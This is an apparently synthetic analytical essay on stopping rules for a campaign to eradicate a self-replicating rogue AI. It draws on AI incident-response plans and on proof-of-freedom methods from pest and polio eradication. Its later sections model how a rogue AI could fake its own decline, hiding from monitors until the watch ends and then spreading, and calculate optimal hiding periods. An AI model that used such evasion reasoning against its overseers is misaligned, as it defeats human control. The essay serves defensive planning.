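# When to end the hunt for a rogue AI that can fake its own decline

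## What is being decided, and why might a rogue AI fake its own collapse?

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and resists attempts to regain control of it. If it can also copy itself from machine to machine, shutting down one machine may leave other copies running. Defenders then need an eradication campaign, which is an effort to find and remove every copy, including the search that continues after the last sighting. Writing on how to respond to a rogue AI is recent, and much of it covers how to notice the loss of control, whom to alert and what to switch off, which are separate problems from how to end a campaign.

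Suppose the campaign has gone well. Defenders once found copies every day, then a few a month, and now they have found none for half a year. The surveillance part of the campaign, called the watch, can continue after active removal has ended. It still occupies analysts and computers and intrudes on the people whose machines it covers. Somebody has to decide whether to end it. In the United States, that decision might go to the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at the research organisation RAND that simulated this committee.

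Whoever decides will want a stopping rule, which tells defenders when to end or reduce the watch. An obvious example is "Stop after twelve quiet months." This works well enough if quiet months mean that the AI is gone, but surviving copies may have stopped spreading so that defenders believe the population has collapsed and stop looking. This tactic is called feigned decline. If it is possible, an adversary that knows or guesses the stopping rule can stay quiet long enough to satisfy it.

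### What the AI needs, and what defenders can see of it

A copy of an AI system consists of its weights (the large file of numbers that determines how the model behaves) and software that lets it act. A copy needs processors and electricity to act, a network to spread, and either money or access to other people's machines to get processors. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the infrastructure an AI relies on its "survival dependencies" and identifies at least five: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI would need all five to function globally, but that some of them alone could be enough for it to survive in one locality or region. Money appears only in a footnote, among the assets an entrenched rogue AI may control, but it probably matters more than robots for a population of small copies that rent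 their computing.

How much defenders can cut off depends on where the copies are. A very capable system that has only just escaped is vulnerable for a short time, because it may still rely on a few machines that defenders can identify. Gruetzemacher contrasts this with a swarm of self-replicating agents of modest to moderate ability. The swarm is hard to eradicate because it is spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, replaces its losses and adapts to the search. Most of what follows about hidden copies applies best to a swarm, or to the remains of one.

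Defenders see only sightings of the AI, never its whole population, and sightings can be ambiguous. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance*, argues that the first signs of an AI emergency would often resemble an ordinary outage or security failure. The last signs could be just as easy to misread. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), adds that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that anyone can modify an open-source model with little oversight.

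Even a perfect log of sightings would not show how many copies of the AI exist, because the number of sightings also depends on how easily each copy is found. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that defenders find growing copies, which spread, at a rate of 0.5 per copy per month, and hidden copies, which do not spread and are harder to find, at a rate of 0.02. Two sightings a month would then be consistent with either four growing copies or a hundred hidden ones. A lack of sightings is also ambiguous, since a lone hidden copy would go unseen for six months about 89 per cent of the time. A lone growing copy would go unseen for that long only about 5 per cent of the time, even if it never multiplied. On these numbers, six months without a sighting nearly rules out growing copies but is little evidence against hidden ones, and one hidden copy may be enough to start the population again.

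### Two errors and who pays for them

Defenders can stop while copies survive, or they can go on watching for an AI that no longer exists.

Stopping too early gives surviving copies of the AI room to grow. If they then reach escape, a size or spread that defenders can no longer contain, everyone bears the loss, including people whose governments had no part in the decision to stop. Gruetzemacher notes that no single nation could manage a widely distributed incident without other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. A country that stops watching too early therefore puts its neighbours at risk as well as itself.

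Watching for an AI that is already gone does harm more slowly than ending the hunt too early. If only surveillance continues, it burdens taxpayers, the companies that host it and the people whose activity it inspects. If defenders are also keeping networks or power shut down, the harm is much greater and reaches people who depend on medical supplies, food deliveries and water. Prolonging a shutdown therefore needs its own justification, beyond the case for continued surveillance.

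The errors also differ in whether anyone discovers them. Defenders learn that they stopped too early when copies reappear, though perhaps only after the officials who ordered the stop have left office. They never learn that a watch was needless, because they never get confirmation that the AI has died out. Meanwhile, officials see the expense of the watch every month but see none from a hidden population, if there is one. If they respond to the expenses they see, they will lean towards stopping whether or not the AI is gone.

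### Why hiding could pay

Growth brings the AI closer to escape but also makes it easier to detect. A spreading copy has to run on processors, send data over networks, and pay for machines or take them over, all of which leaves traces. A copy that stays dormant leaves few traces but gets no closer to escape. Waiting is also risky, because defenders may find the copy anyway and newer systems may make it obsolete. Gruetzemacher remarks that a system aware of its coming replacement may take significant risks; such a system would gain little from a long wait. For a system that can wait, the decision depends heavily on whether defenders will stop searching while some copies remain.

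An AI that hides because it expects the search to end differs from a target that is merely hard to find. A lost sea mine is just as hard to find whatever the navy announces about next year's budget, and more ships and better sonar lower the odds that it is still there. A strategic hider would change its behaviour in response to the announcement. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the AI's copies would do if they had good information that the watch would never end. If they would stay inactive anyway, they are merely hard to find, but if they would take their chances and spread, their silence was a response to the expected end of the search. The distinction depends only on whether the AI's behaviour varies with the prospects of the search, so it doesn't require a view on whether an AI has intentions in the human sense.

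A longer search is better against a mine, which can't react to it. But if a rogue AI is hiding strategically, moving a published end date from one year to two may only make it stay silent for longer, though defenders may find some copies in the extra year. The two targets look the same from outside for as long as the watch lasts. The AI's return would reveal the difference, but that is what defenders most want to prevent. Whether any present AI system could carry out such a plan is a question of evidence, separate from whether the plan would benefit the AI.

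### Containment first, then neutralization

Gruetzemacher describes this situation closely, but in prose and without a formal model. The framework covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, a definition taken from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Defenders can plan a response only to incidents where regaining control is possible. The remedy for the rest is to harden infrastructure beforehand, so that fewer incidents become irreversible.

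Among the costly incidents Gruetzemacher separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, such as a runaway interaction among many AI systems, the trouble stops when someone breaks the connection, so automatic circuit breakers suit it, much like the halts that interrupt stock trading in a crash. An adversary adapts. Against one, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation through three classes of measures:

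| Class | Typical measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, with disruption of no more than one data centre |
| 1 | Cutting or segmenting networks, denying computing power, coordinating internationally |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and production, with catastrophic side effects |

Each step stays in force until verification confirms that the threat is gone. Before responders move to the next class of measures, the harm from the incident should be roughly as large as the harm those measures would cause.

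The response then has two stages. In the first, containment, defenders attack the AI's survival dependencies so that it can no longer operate freely. Gruetzemacher accepts that the AI may survive in a contained state. In the second, threat neutralization, defenders remove what is left, and they must finish before lifting the measures that achieved containment. Lifting them sooner "essentially resets the clock", and the danger returns at nearly its original size.

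Gruetzemacher gives two reasons to expect that return. First, when operators restore machines and networks, they are likely to restore the rogue AI along with them, so a campaign that ends too early can fail even if the AI never planned anything. Second, a contained AI may have prepared for defeat by leaving something dormant behind, set to revive when there are signs that the world is relaxing its guard. It would come back knowing what had gone wrong the first time. Because the end of the campaign would trigger its return, this is effectively a feigned decline.

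Gruetzemacher considers a proposal by Michael Vermeer of RAND for a hypothetical "hunter/killer" AI that would seek out and destroy rogue copies, and notes that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunted. The only method Gruetzemacher calls surefire is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring power while keeping networks and consumer devices disconnected. The losses would be extreme. The AI would probably stay hidden during this time, and defenders with disabled equipment and no visible enemy would find it "very tempting" to switch everything back on. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to existential.

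This reasoning about what an adversary would have cause to do has no data behind it, and there is no estimate of how long a silent AI would wait or how likely one is. The rule itself has a larger gap. Defenders are to keep every measure in place until verification is complete, yet Gruetzemacher places both detection and verification largely outside the paper's scope. Gruetzemacher also writes that the response should still function if verification works poorly. That is plausible when escalating, because a government can act on strong suspicion, but much less plausible when lifting measures. If defenders cannot verify that the AI is gone, the framework leaves them either to keep the measures forever or to lift them on a guess. A footnote suggests that verification may often be easier for catastrophic incidents than for small ones. That may well be true at the outset, because catastrophes are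 conspicuous, but a handful of silent copies would be hard to spot afterwards.

### Standing down in the response plans of 2025

Gruetzemacher built on three response plans from the year before, and it would be natural to look there for the missing criterion.

Somani and colleagues found that industry safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The summary of their report recommends shared criteria for detection, escalation protocols with regular exercises, and containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". None of the recommendations concerns how a response ends. A second RAND paper from 2025, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues for planning and offers an initial outline. Gruetzemacher describes the paper as covering institutional and governance prerequisites, and does not mention any criterion in it for standing down.

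The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out indicators and graded levels, with a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms at level 5. Such a scale helps analysts decide when to worry more, but defenders cannot simply read it in reverse to decide when to worry less, because a rogue AI faking its decline would also make the indicators fade.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes nearer to an answer, although it is about deployed AI systems and not a hunt. It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once a malfunction triggers it. The loss may happen immediately or be delayed, for example while the system accumulates resources. If it is delayed, the playbook warns, people will plausibly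 not know whether a loss is pending or why it has not happened yet. Defenders facing a silent AI are in much the same position.

Stix and colleagues advise keeping the danger in "perennial" suspension through threat modelling, emergency plans, control measures and stringent monitoring, but they leave a full account of what that would take outside the scope of their work. The closest they come to a condition for relaxing these measures is a guarantee that the probability of a triggering malfunction is zero, which they think is extraordinarily difficult to establish. If a campaign to eradicate a rogue AI required the same certainty, monitoring would never end, no matter how long the AI had been silent or how small the remaining risk was.

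## How do defenders decide to stop when the target does not react?

People who eradicate weeds, feral pigs and viruses stop without ever getting the kind of guarantee that Stix and colleagues had in mind for AI systems. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call it "fanciful" to be sure that an invasive species has gone, because seeds lie dormant in the soil and surveyors overlook plants. They ask instead when another survey would cost more than it is worth. Defenders hunting a rogue AI would probably use the same methods, which assume that the target behaves the same way whether or not the search is about to end.

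Many programmes use a rule of thumb instead of a calculation. A common one is to stop after two years without a detection for animals, or three to five years for weeds. Kangaroo Island in Australia followed the two-year rule. According to Country News' *Kangaroo Island now free of feral pigs*, the programme there removed 878 pigs, including the last known sows in March 2024, and that July began a two-year "proof-of-freedom" phase in which nobody detected a pig. ConservationBytes' *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), an account by a member of the programme's advisory committee, describes extensive surveillance of high-risk areas during those two years. That surveillance makes the result believable, but the two-year rule doesn't require any, so a programme could satisfy it without looking for pigs at all.

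### How much a silent month proves

The better method starts from the rate at which a search finds the target if the target is there. Call this rate λ (lambda) and measure it per month. A surviving target then has a probability of exp(−λt) of going unseen for t months. If the target is gone, silence is certain, leaving false alarms aside. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

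odds of survival after t silent months = starting odds × exp(−λt)

The odds are the probability that the target survives divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1. With λ at 0.5, the invented rate used earlier for growing copies of an AI, the odds halve about every six weeks. If defenders began at 50 per cent, the probability that the target survives should fall to 4.7 per cent after six silent months and 0.25 per cent after twelve.

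The formula treats the survivors as a single copy. This is cautious, because if there were ten, each equally likely to be detected, finding nothing would be much stronger evidence that they were gone. The rate λ also depends on search effort. In a month when nobody searches, λ is zero and the odds don't change, which is why ecologists record kilometres walked and nights of camera operation. In Australia, the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *Proof of Freedom Strategy 2023* (2023) uses this kind of updating to turn surveillance results into a degree of certainty that the ants have gone.

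The pig hunt on Santa Cruz Island, off California, shows how λ can be estimated. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Pig Hunters Complete Work on Santa Cruz Island* (2007) reported that professional hunters began killing the island's feral pigs in April 2005. The owners declared success in August 2007, after 5,036 kills. The last confirmed kill was the year before, and the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed* describes monitoring between that kill and the declaration. Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, used the hunting records to estimate how the chance of detecting a pig rose with the effort spent on each hunting method, then calculated how much fruitless searching would justify declaring success.

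The answer depended heavily on how confident people had been before monitoring began, unless searchers covered more than 30 kilometres per square kilometre of island from the air, or 38 on the ground. This follows from the formula, because enough searching makes exp(−λt) so small that people who started with quite different beliefs end up agreeing.

It therefore matters who supplies the starting odds. In *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) studied a campaign on another island off California. They asked employees of the organisation running it how likely the campaign was to have succeeded. The employees knew the ground best, but they also had a reason to hope it had worked. A government that had spent two years and a lot of money hunting a rogue AI would be in a similar position.

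### When another month is not worth its cost

Managers who can calculate the probability of survival must still decide how low it should be before they stop. Some fix a threshold, usually 5 or 1 per cent. This is easy to explain, but Regan and colleagues object that the number is arbitrary because it ignores both the cost of searching and the damage a survivor could do. The overall risk of error also grows when several countries each apply a fixed threshold. If ten countries each stop at 95 per cent confidence, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. A population of AI copies spread over many jurisdictions would survive if just one jurisdiction wrongly concluded that its copies were gone.

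Regan and colleagues propose searching until the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that watching for a rogue AI costs 1 unit a month and that, if a copy survives, each month of watching averts an expected loss of 800 units. If p is the probability that a copy survives, another month is worth 800p and costs 1, so defenders should stop when p falls below 1/800, or 0.125 per cent. If p starts at 50 per cent and λ is 0.5, that takes 13.4 months of silence. Defenders only need to consider the next month, because p keeps falling while the silence lasts, so if that month isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

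Written out in full, the length of the search is

t = ln[starting odds × (B/c − 1)] / λ

where B is the monthly loss averted if a copy survives, c is the monthly cost of the watch, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example this is ln(799)/0.5.

Errors in the estimated loss or the starting probability change the stopping time only modestly, because both are inside the logarithm. If the loss averted is really 8,000 a month, ten times the estimate, defenders should search for only 4.6 months longer. If they should have started at 90 per cent instead of 50, they need another 4.4 months. The detection rate, λ, is outside the logarithm and divides the whole expression, so if the true rate is a tenth of the estimate, reaching the same level of confidence takes ten times as long. Defenders therefore need a careful estimate of λ, but a rough figure for the stakes is enough as long as it is finite.

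On San Nicolas, the cost of wrongly declaring the island free of cats was unusually easy to estimate. Ramsey and colleagues took it to be the cost of running the whole programme again, US$1.4 million. The team had removed 57 cats by April 2010, and the model estimated that between one and four remained, most likely one. Cameras had already photographed one survivor several times, and in June they photographed another. After removing both, the team had to decide how much more to search. Searching 75 kilometres for fresh tracks, droppings and other signs would minimise the combined cost of searching and of a false declaration. By the end of August the team had searched 270 kilometres and run cameras for 3,294 camera-nights, and had found nothing.

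Defenders could not estimate the loss from a rogue AI's escape in this way, because there would be no second campaign whose budget could stand in for the loss. They would have to guess B, but the logarithm limits the harm from a bad guess. The rule breaks down only if they treat the loss as infinite, because the threshold then falls to zero and the search never ends.

Getting λ wrong is the more serious danger, and it can happen even with a target as passive as a weed. Regan and colleagues applied their rule to bitterweed (*Helenium amarum*), a North American annual that took 39 years to eradicate from Australia, and concluded that managers had searched for longer than necessary. Their method required estimates of how easily surveyors detect the plant and how long it persists unseen, which are hard to obtain. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an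 invasive species*, used the same data but inferred the probability of survival directly from past sightings. They found that managers should declare the weed eradicated after 11 years of surveys without a sighting, whereas Regan's method gave 3.

That is nearly a fourfold difference for a plant, which does not react to the search. Rout and McCarthy attribute the difference to the much higher survival probabilities that their equation produces. Neither answer is obviously right, but a manager choosing between them would want to know how bad a mistake could be before settling for three years.

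Dormant seeds are only a partial parallel to hidden copies of an AI. Both can sit unseen for years and then start a population again, but seeds lose the ability to germinate as they age, so the chance of regrowth falls even between surveys. A stored copy of an AI doesn't age this way, although the machine that holds it eventually wears out. A rogue AI might also react to the end of a search, which seeds and lost sea mines don't do.

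### Polio and the silent infection

Polio is closer to the problem of a hidden AI, because most infections cause no paralysis and so go unnoticed. Certifying the world free of wild poliovirus requires at least three consecutive years without finding the virus, and secure containment in every laboratory that keeps it.

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, ran computer simulations of a population of 200,000 to see how long silent infections continue after paralytic cases have stopped. After two years without a case, the probability that the virus was still circulating could be as high as 38 per cent. If officials had only paralytic cases to go on, three case-free years would leave them slightly less than 95 per cent certain that the virus had died out in a single large town. Even after five years, the probability of silent transmission could still be between 0.1 and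 1 per cent.

The simulations also show a problem that the simple formula leaves out. Vaccination reduces infections, which lengthens the gaps between paralytic cases, so a gap of a given length becomes weaker evidence of eradication as the campaign nears success. Officials who judged a late gap by the case rate from early in the campaign would stop too soon, even though the virus does not react to the campaign.

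The remedy is to look for the virus itself. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2016) defines its target as wild poliovirus, not the disease it causes. A researcher quoted by Infection Control Today argued that once people think they have eradicated polio, they should probably intensify environmental surveillance, such as sewage testing, in case the virus persists at very low levels, although the usual instinct is to cut surveillance when cases stop. For a rogue AI, defenders would similarly search machines for inactive copies instead of waiting for active ones to cause trouble. If such a search worked, defenders would be more likely to find hidden copies, so a month with no sign of the AI would be stronger evidence that it was gone.

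Polio officials have also dealt with hopeful insiders. Smith, Leke and colleagues describe a certification process that drew on experience with smallpox and relies on independent groups of experts at the global, regional and country levels. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative keeps its certification commissions out of eradication operations. Defenders could easily copy this arrangement by letting people who had not run the campaign decide when to end a watch. Independent judges would be less inclined to choose wishful starting odds, though they would know λ no better than anyone else.

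### When the target sets its own detection rate

Pest managers know that a falling catch can mislead them. *Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests* (Ramsey and Will, 2012) describes a commonly used graph in which the total number of animals removed climbs with effort and then levels off. The graph looks the same whether no animals are left or the traps or hunters can no longer catch those that remain, because the animals were always wary or have learned to be. Ramsey and Will therefore recommend running a separate monitoring method alongside the main removal method. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end* (2007) describes how managers on Santa Cruz Island, who had the same worry, designed their programme to make it more likely that finding no pigs meant none were left, and not that the pigs had "become better at escaping detection".

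A second method helps a great deal against a pig that avoids traps, because the pig still has to walk past cameras and leave droppings. Surviving pigs also breed, which makes them easier to find the next year, so continued searching tends to make up for a low detection rate. This doesn't work for a hidden copy of an AI, because it doesn't spread.

Suppose the surviving copy is hidden, and defenders find hidden copies at a monthly rate μ (mu) of 0.02 instead of 0.5. They don't know the rate has changed and keep using the one they measured while copies were spreading. Both columns of the table start from a 50 per cent chance of survival.

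| Silent months | Probability of survival by the standard rule (λ = 0.5) | Correct probability if any survivor is hidden (μ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 47% |
| 12 | 0.25% | 44% |
| 24 | 0.0006% | 38% |
| 60 | effectively zero | 23% |
| 120 | effectively zero | 8.3% |
| 334 | effectively zero | 0.125% |

After a year of silence, defenders following the standard rule would put the probability that the AI had survived at 0.25 per cent, when the correct figure is 44 per cent. They would stop watching at 13.4 months, with the true probability still at 43 per cent. To reach their target of 0.125 per cent, they would have to wait 334 months, or almost 28 years.

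Defenders who knew that any survivor was hidden might reasonably stop before that. If watching prevents losses only by finding copies, a month of it averts 32 units of loss against a hidden copy, one twenty-fifth of the 800 it averts against one that isn't hidden. Another month is then worthwhile only while the probability of survival is above 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Defenders would still need to watch for 172 months, more than 14 years, to reach that point. If watching also discourages copies from spreading, it is worth more than this calculation allows, and they should continue longer.

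Competent defenders would consider both the possibility that a surviving copy is growing and the possibility that it is hidden, then update on the evidence. Even a little suspicion that it is hidden changes the result. Suppose defenders again start with a 50 per cent chance that a copy survives, but think there is a one in ten chance that a surviving copy is hidden and that it is otherwise growing. After twelve silent months, they should put survival at about 7.5 per cent, thirty times the standard figure, and nearly all of that comes from the hidden case. They would need 219 months to reach 0.125 per cent.

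Better measurement doesn't solve the problem either. On Santa Cruz Island, Ramsey and colleagues could learn the detection rate from thousands of kills and apply it to any remaining pigs, because pigs would not change their habits as the hunt neared its end. Defenders hunting an AI could measure λ just as carefully from the copies they found while it was spreading. But when a copy stops spreading, its detection rate drops from λ to μ, and the measurement no longer applies to it. The standard rule fails here because it treats the detection rate as a fixed property of the search, when the target controls it.

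## When does hiding until the watch ends pay better than growing?

Defenders who followed the standard rule would stop watching after 13.4 silent months. An AI that knew this could hide for those months or grow at once, and a small mathematical model is enough to work out which is better for it. The model is an illustration assembled from standard parts, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Whether its answers rise or fall as the inputs change is therefore more reliable than the number of months in any one answer.

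### Two options and four rates

At any moment the surviving copies are either growing or hidden, and the AI can switch between the two without penalty. Its payoff is 1 if it escapes and 0 if defenders find it. Everything else depends on four constant monthly rates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Monthly rate | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | A growing population escapes | 0.05 | 20 months |
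| λ | Defenders find growing copies while the watch lasts | 0.5 | 2 months |
| μ | Defenders find and remove hidden copies while the watch lasts | 0.02 | 50 months |
| r | The AI discounts later success | 0.01 | 100 months |

Concealment appears only as the difference between λ and μ. The discount rate r can stand for a risk, such as newer systems making the AI obsolete before it escapes, or for impatience. If r stands for obsolescence, the value of the AI's position is the probability that it will escape. The figures below use the obsolescence interpretation except where the text mentions impatience.

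When several events compete at constant rates, the chance that a particular one comes first is its own rate divided by the total. If the AI grows under a steady watch, its position is therefore worth

g/(g + λ + r) = 0.05/0.56 = 0.089

or about a 9 per cent chance of escape. Once the watch has ended, λ drops out and the same growth is worth

g/(g + r) = 0.05/0.06 = 0.833.

Growing becomes more than nine times as valuable once the watch ends. Copies cannot escape while they stay hidden, so hiding forever is worth nothing. Hiding helps only if copies survive until growing is safer.

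### Comparing one short interval

To find the AI's best plan, compare growing with hiding for one very short interval, dt. Let V be the value of the AI's position if it comes through the interval undetected. The two options are then worth approximately

growing: g·dt + [1 − (g + λ + r)·dt]·V

hiding: [1 − (μ + r)·dt]·V

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves [g − (g + λ − μ)·V]·dt. The discount rate has cancelled, because the AI ages equally fast whichever it does. Growing is better only while

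V < g/(g + λ − μ) = 0.05/0.53 = 0.094.

The same condition can be written as g(1 − V) > (λ − μ)V. Growing gives the AI a chance, at rate g, of raising the value of its position from V to 1, but it also adds λ − μ to the rate at which defenders find the AI and it loses V. The AI should therefore grow when V is low, because it has little to lose, and hide when V is high.

The AI's prospects are good because it expects the watch to end. If a watch at this intensity never ended, the AI's position would be worth 0.089, just below the threshold of 0.094, so growing would always be better. This holds at any rates, because g/(g + λ + r) is always smaller than g/(g + λ − μ), so in this model the AI hides from a steady watch only if it expects the watch to end or weaken.

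### Working back from a known end date

Suppose defenders announce an end date and keep to it, and the AI believes them. Just before that date, the AI's position is worth nearly 0.833, far above the threshold, so its copies hide. If the date were random, the AI would know less about when the hunt ends, and that case needs a separate calculation.

Earlier in the campaign the position is worth less, because hidden copies still have to survive until the end. The monthly cost of waiting is k = μ + r = 0.03. With s months left, a population that hides until the end has a position worth

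V = [g/(g + r)] × exp(−ks).

The AI is indifferent between growing and hiding when this equals g/(g + λ − μ). Solving for s gives the length of the hiding period:

s = ln(R)/k, where R = (g + λ − μ)/(g + r)

R is the value of the AI's position after the watch ends, divided by its value at the point of indifference. In the example, R is 0.53/0.06, or 8.83. Copies therefore do better by hiding than by growing for the last ln(8.83)/0.03 = 72.6 months of the watch, or about six years.

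Growing is better whenever more than 72.6 months are left. This holds however long the watch has left to run, because the value of growing settles towards 0.089 and stays below the threshold. The best plan therefore switches at most once, from growing to hiding.

Under the formula, hiding can be worthwhile only if R is greater than 1, which simplifies to λ > μ + r. The example easily meets this condition, since λ is 0.5 and μ + r is 0.03. The condition would fail only if growing copies were scarcely easier to find than hidden ones, or if the AI were going out of date nearly as fast as defenders could find it.

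| Length of the announced campaign | The AI's best plan | Value to the AI at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No watch | Grow at once | 0.83 |
| 13.4 months | Hide throughout | 0.56 |
| 24 months | Hide throughout | 0.41 |
| 60 months | Hide throughout | 0.14 |
| 84 months | Grow for 11.4 months, then hide | 0.089 |
| 120 months | Grow for 47.4 months, then hide | 0.089 |

The standard rule recommended the 13.4-month campaign. An AI that grew throughout it would have a position worth about 0.09, and hiding would be worth roughly six times as much. Around 76 per cent of hidden populations would survive until the campaign ended.

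### What silence means in a short campaign and a long one

If the campaign is shorter than 72.6 months, the AI hides for all of it. A longer watch still helps defenders, but slowly. Extending it from one year to two lowers the value of the AI's position from 0.58 to 0.41, partly because defenders find about a fifth of the surviving hidden populations in the extra year and partly because the AI gets older.

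In a longer campaign the AI grows first, and any copies still undetected go quiet near the end, so most of the evidence comes early. The 84-month example again starts from a 50 per cent chance that the AI has survived. For the first 11.4 months a surviving AI would be growing, and defenders would probably find it or see it escape. If neither happens, the probability of survival falls to about 0.19 per cent, hundreds of times lower than at the start. Another six years of silence reduces it only by a further factor of about four, to 0.045 per cent, because any copies left by then are hiding.

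If the campaign were instead announced to last 72 months, the AI would hide for all of it, and silence to the end would leave a 19 per cent chance that it had survived. Announcing one more year of watching seems to make an enormous difference only because the AI then gambles at the start. About 9 per cent of the time, the gamble succeeds and the AI escapes.

Planning around that contrast would be reckless. If the true μ were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the AI would hide for up to 110 months, so it would hide through all of an 84-month campaign. Defenders could then mistake a year of hiding for a year of failed growth. The same could happen if the AI expected a future government to cancel the campaign early. Defenders can interpret the early silence correctly only if they know when the AI expects the campaign to end, and its beliefs are at least as hard to observe as its copies.

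The calculation also corrects an earlier one, which gave defenders reason to watch for 172 months if they knew that any survivor was hidden. An AI that knew and believed that end date would grow for the first 99 months and only then hide.

Growing first and hiding later has a parallel in research on computer worms. Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, model an attacker who can infect machines with either of two variants. One keeps spreading and is visible to the network's defenders, while the other does not spread and is invisible to them. The attacker gains from the total number of infected machines but is penalized more as the number of visible ones rises. Although the attacker could use any mixture of the two variants and vary it continuously, Eshghi and colleagues prove that the best plan is to use only the spreading variant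 up to a single moment and only the invisible one from then on. In their simulations, the best fixed mixture typically did about 10 per cent worse.

But their attacker goes quiet for a different reason. The model counts damage only within a fixed period, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for it to end. Spreading is more useful early in the period, when each new infection has more time to cause others. The rogue AI goes quiet because its best opportunity comes after the watch. An observer who saw a program's spread slow down could not tell from that alone which reason applied.

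### Which detection rate matters

Defenders can try to get better at finding growing copies, which raises λ, or at finding hidden ones, which raises μ, and these changes have very different effects on hiding.

| Change from the baseline | R | Hiding period | Value of growing under a steady watch | Value to the AI of a two-year campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 72.6 months | 0.089 | 0.41 |
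| λ doubled to 1 | 17.2 | 94.8 months | 0.047 | 0.41 |
| μ raised to 0.10 | 7.5 | 18.3 months | 0.089 | 0.09 |
| μ lowered to 0 | 9.17 | 221.6 months | 0.089 | 0.66 |

Doubling λ lengthens the hiding period by almost two years, because growing becomes worse compared with waiting. Raising μ to 0.10 cuts the hiding period by three quarters. In the formula, λ appears only inside the logarithm, so even a large change in it has a modest effect. Because μ also appears in k, which divides the whole expression, raising it directly increases the loss from each month of waiting. For a target that did not react, the divisor was λ instead.

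If μ is zero, ageing is the only drawback to waiting, and the AI can hide for more than 18 years. Investing heavily in catching active copies would then not shorten its wait.

Doubling λ still nearly halves the value of growing under a steady watch, from 0.089 to 0.047. It also makes defenders more likely to catch an AI that cannot hide, does not know the end date or never thought of hiding. But in a two-year campaign against an AI that does hide, even a hundredfold increase in λ achieves nothing, because the AI never enters the state in which λ applies.

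Raising λ can even make the copies go silent. Suppose that 84 months of a campaign remain and the copies are growing, which is their best choice in the baseline case, when defenders deploy a new detector that doubles λ. The hiding period lengthens to 94.8 months, which is more than the time remaining, so the copies go quiet at once. Sightings stop soon after the new detector arrives, and defenders would naturally conclude that it had eliminated the copies.

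Whether the new detector has made anyone safer depends on what r stands for. If r is the risk of obsolescence, the detector has helped, because the AI's chance of escape falls from 8.9 to 6.7 per cent even though the copies go into hiding. If r is only impatience, the AI never goes out of date, and an escape in seven years counts as much as one next month. Growing at once would have given the AI a 9 per cent chance of escaping. Hiding for 84 months gives it a 19 per cent chance of surviving to the end of the watch, after which nothing in the model prevents its escape. The new detector would then have doubled the risk, while leaving the AI worse off by its own reckoning because it puts a low value on a distant success. Defenders would gain some time to harden their systems, but they should not assume that a detector makes them safer because it makes the AI worse off.

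Raising either of the other two rates shortens the hiding period. An AI that becomes obsolete quickly has less reason to wait. With r at 0.10, it is out of date after ten months on average, and the hiding period is 10.5 months. This fits Gruetzemacher's remark about systems that expect to be replaced. An AI that can escape quickly also waits less, because each month of growing gives it a better chance of escape. Raising g to 0.5 shortens the hiding period to 21.8 months.

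The worm model gives the opposite result on this last point. In the simulations by Eshghi and colleagues, the faster the visible variant spread from machine to machine, the sooner the attacker switched to the quiet one, because their penalty for visibility grows with the number of spreading machines, which rises quickly when the spread is fast. In the illustrative model, λ is the same for ten growing copies as for ten thousand. If a larger population is easier to notice, as seems likely, a fast-growing AI might go quiet earlier than the formula predicts.

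### How the assumptions bend the result

The model treats all the copies as one player making a single decision, so they all go quiet together. If the copies decide separately, one that keeps spreading can expose the rest, and a silence of several years becomes harder to maintain. So the model probably overstates how well a divided population could hide on purpose, although copies that don't act together may fall silent in other ways.

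*Being found is final.* One discovery ends the game in the model, whereas real defenders might find three copies and miss a fourth. Allowing for this slightly lengthens the hiding period, unless finding copies does very little damage to the population. Less damaging discoveries reduce the AI's reason to hide, but they also reduce what it risks losing while it waits. If each discovery destroys only half the value of the AI's position, this halves the effect of both λ and μ, and the hiding period rises slightly to 79 months. If each discovery destroys only a tenth of the value, the period falls to 41 months, and if discovery does no damage, the AI never hides.

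Under a rule that counts quiet months, defenders restart the count if they find one growing copy, and the remaining copies have to wait all over again. This delay is a further disadvantage of growing or getting caught, and it strengthens the case for staying silent.

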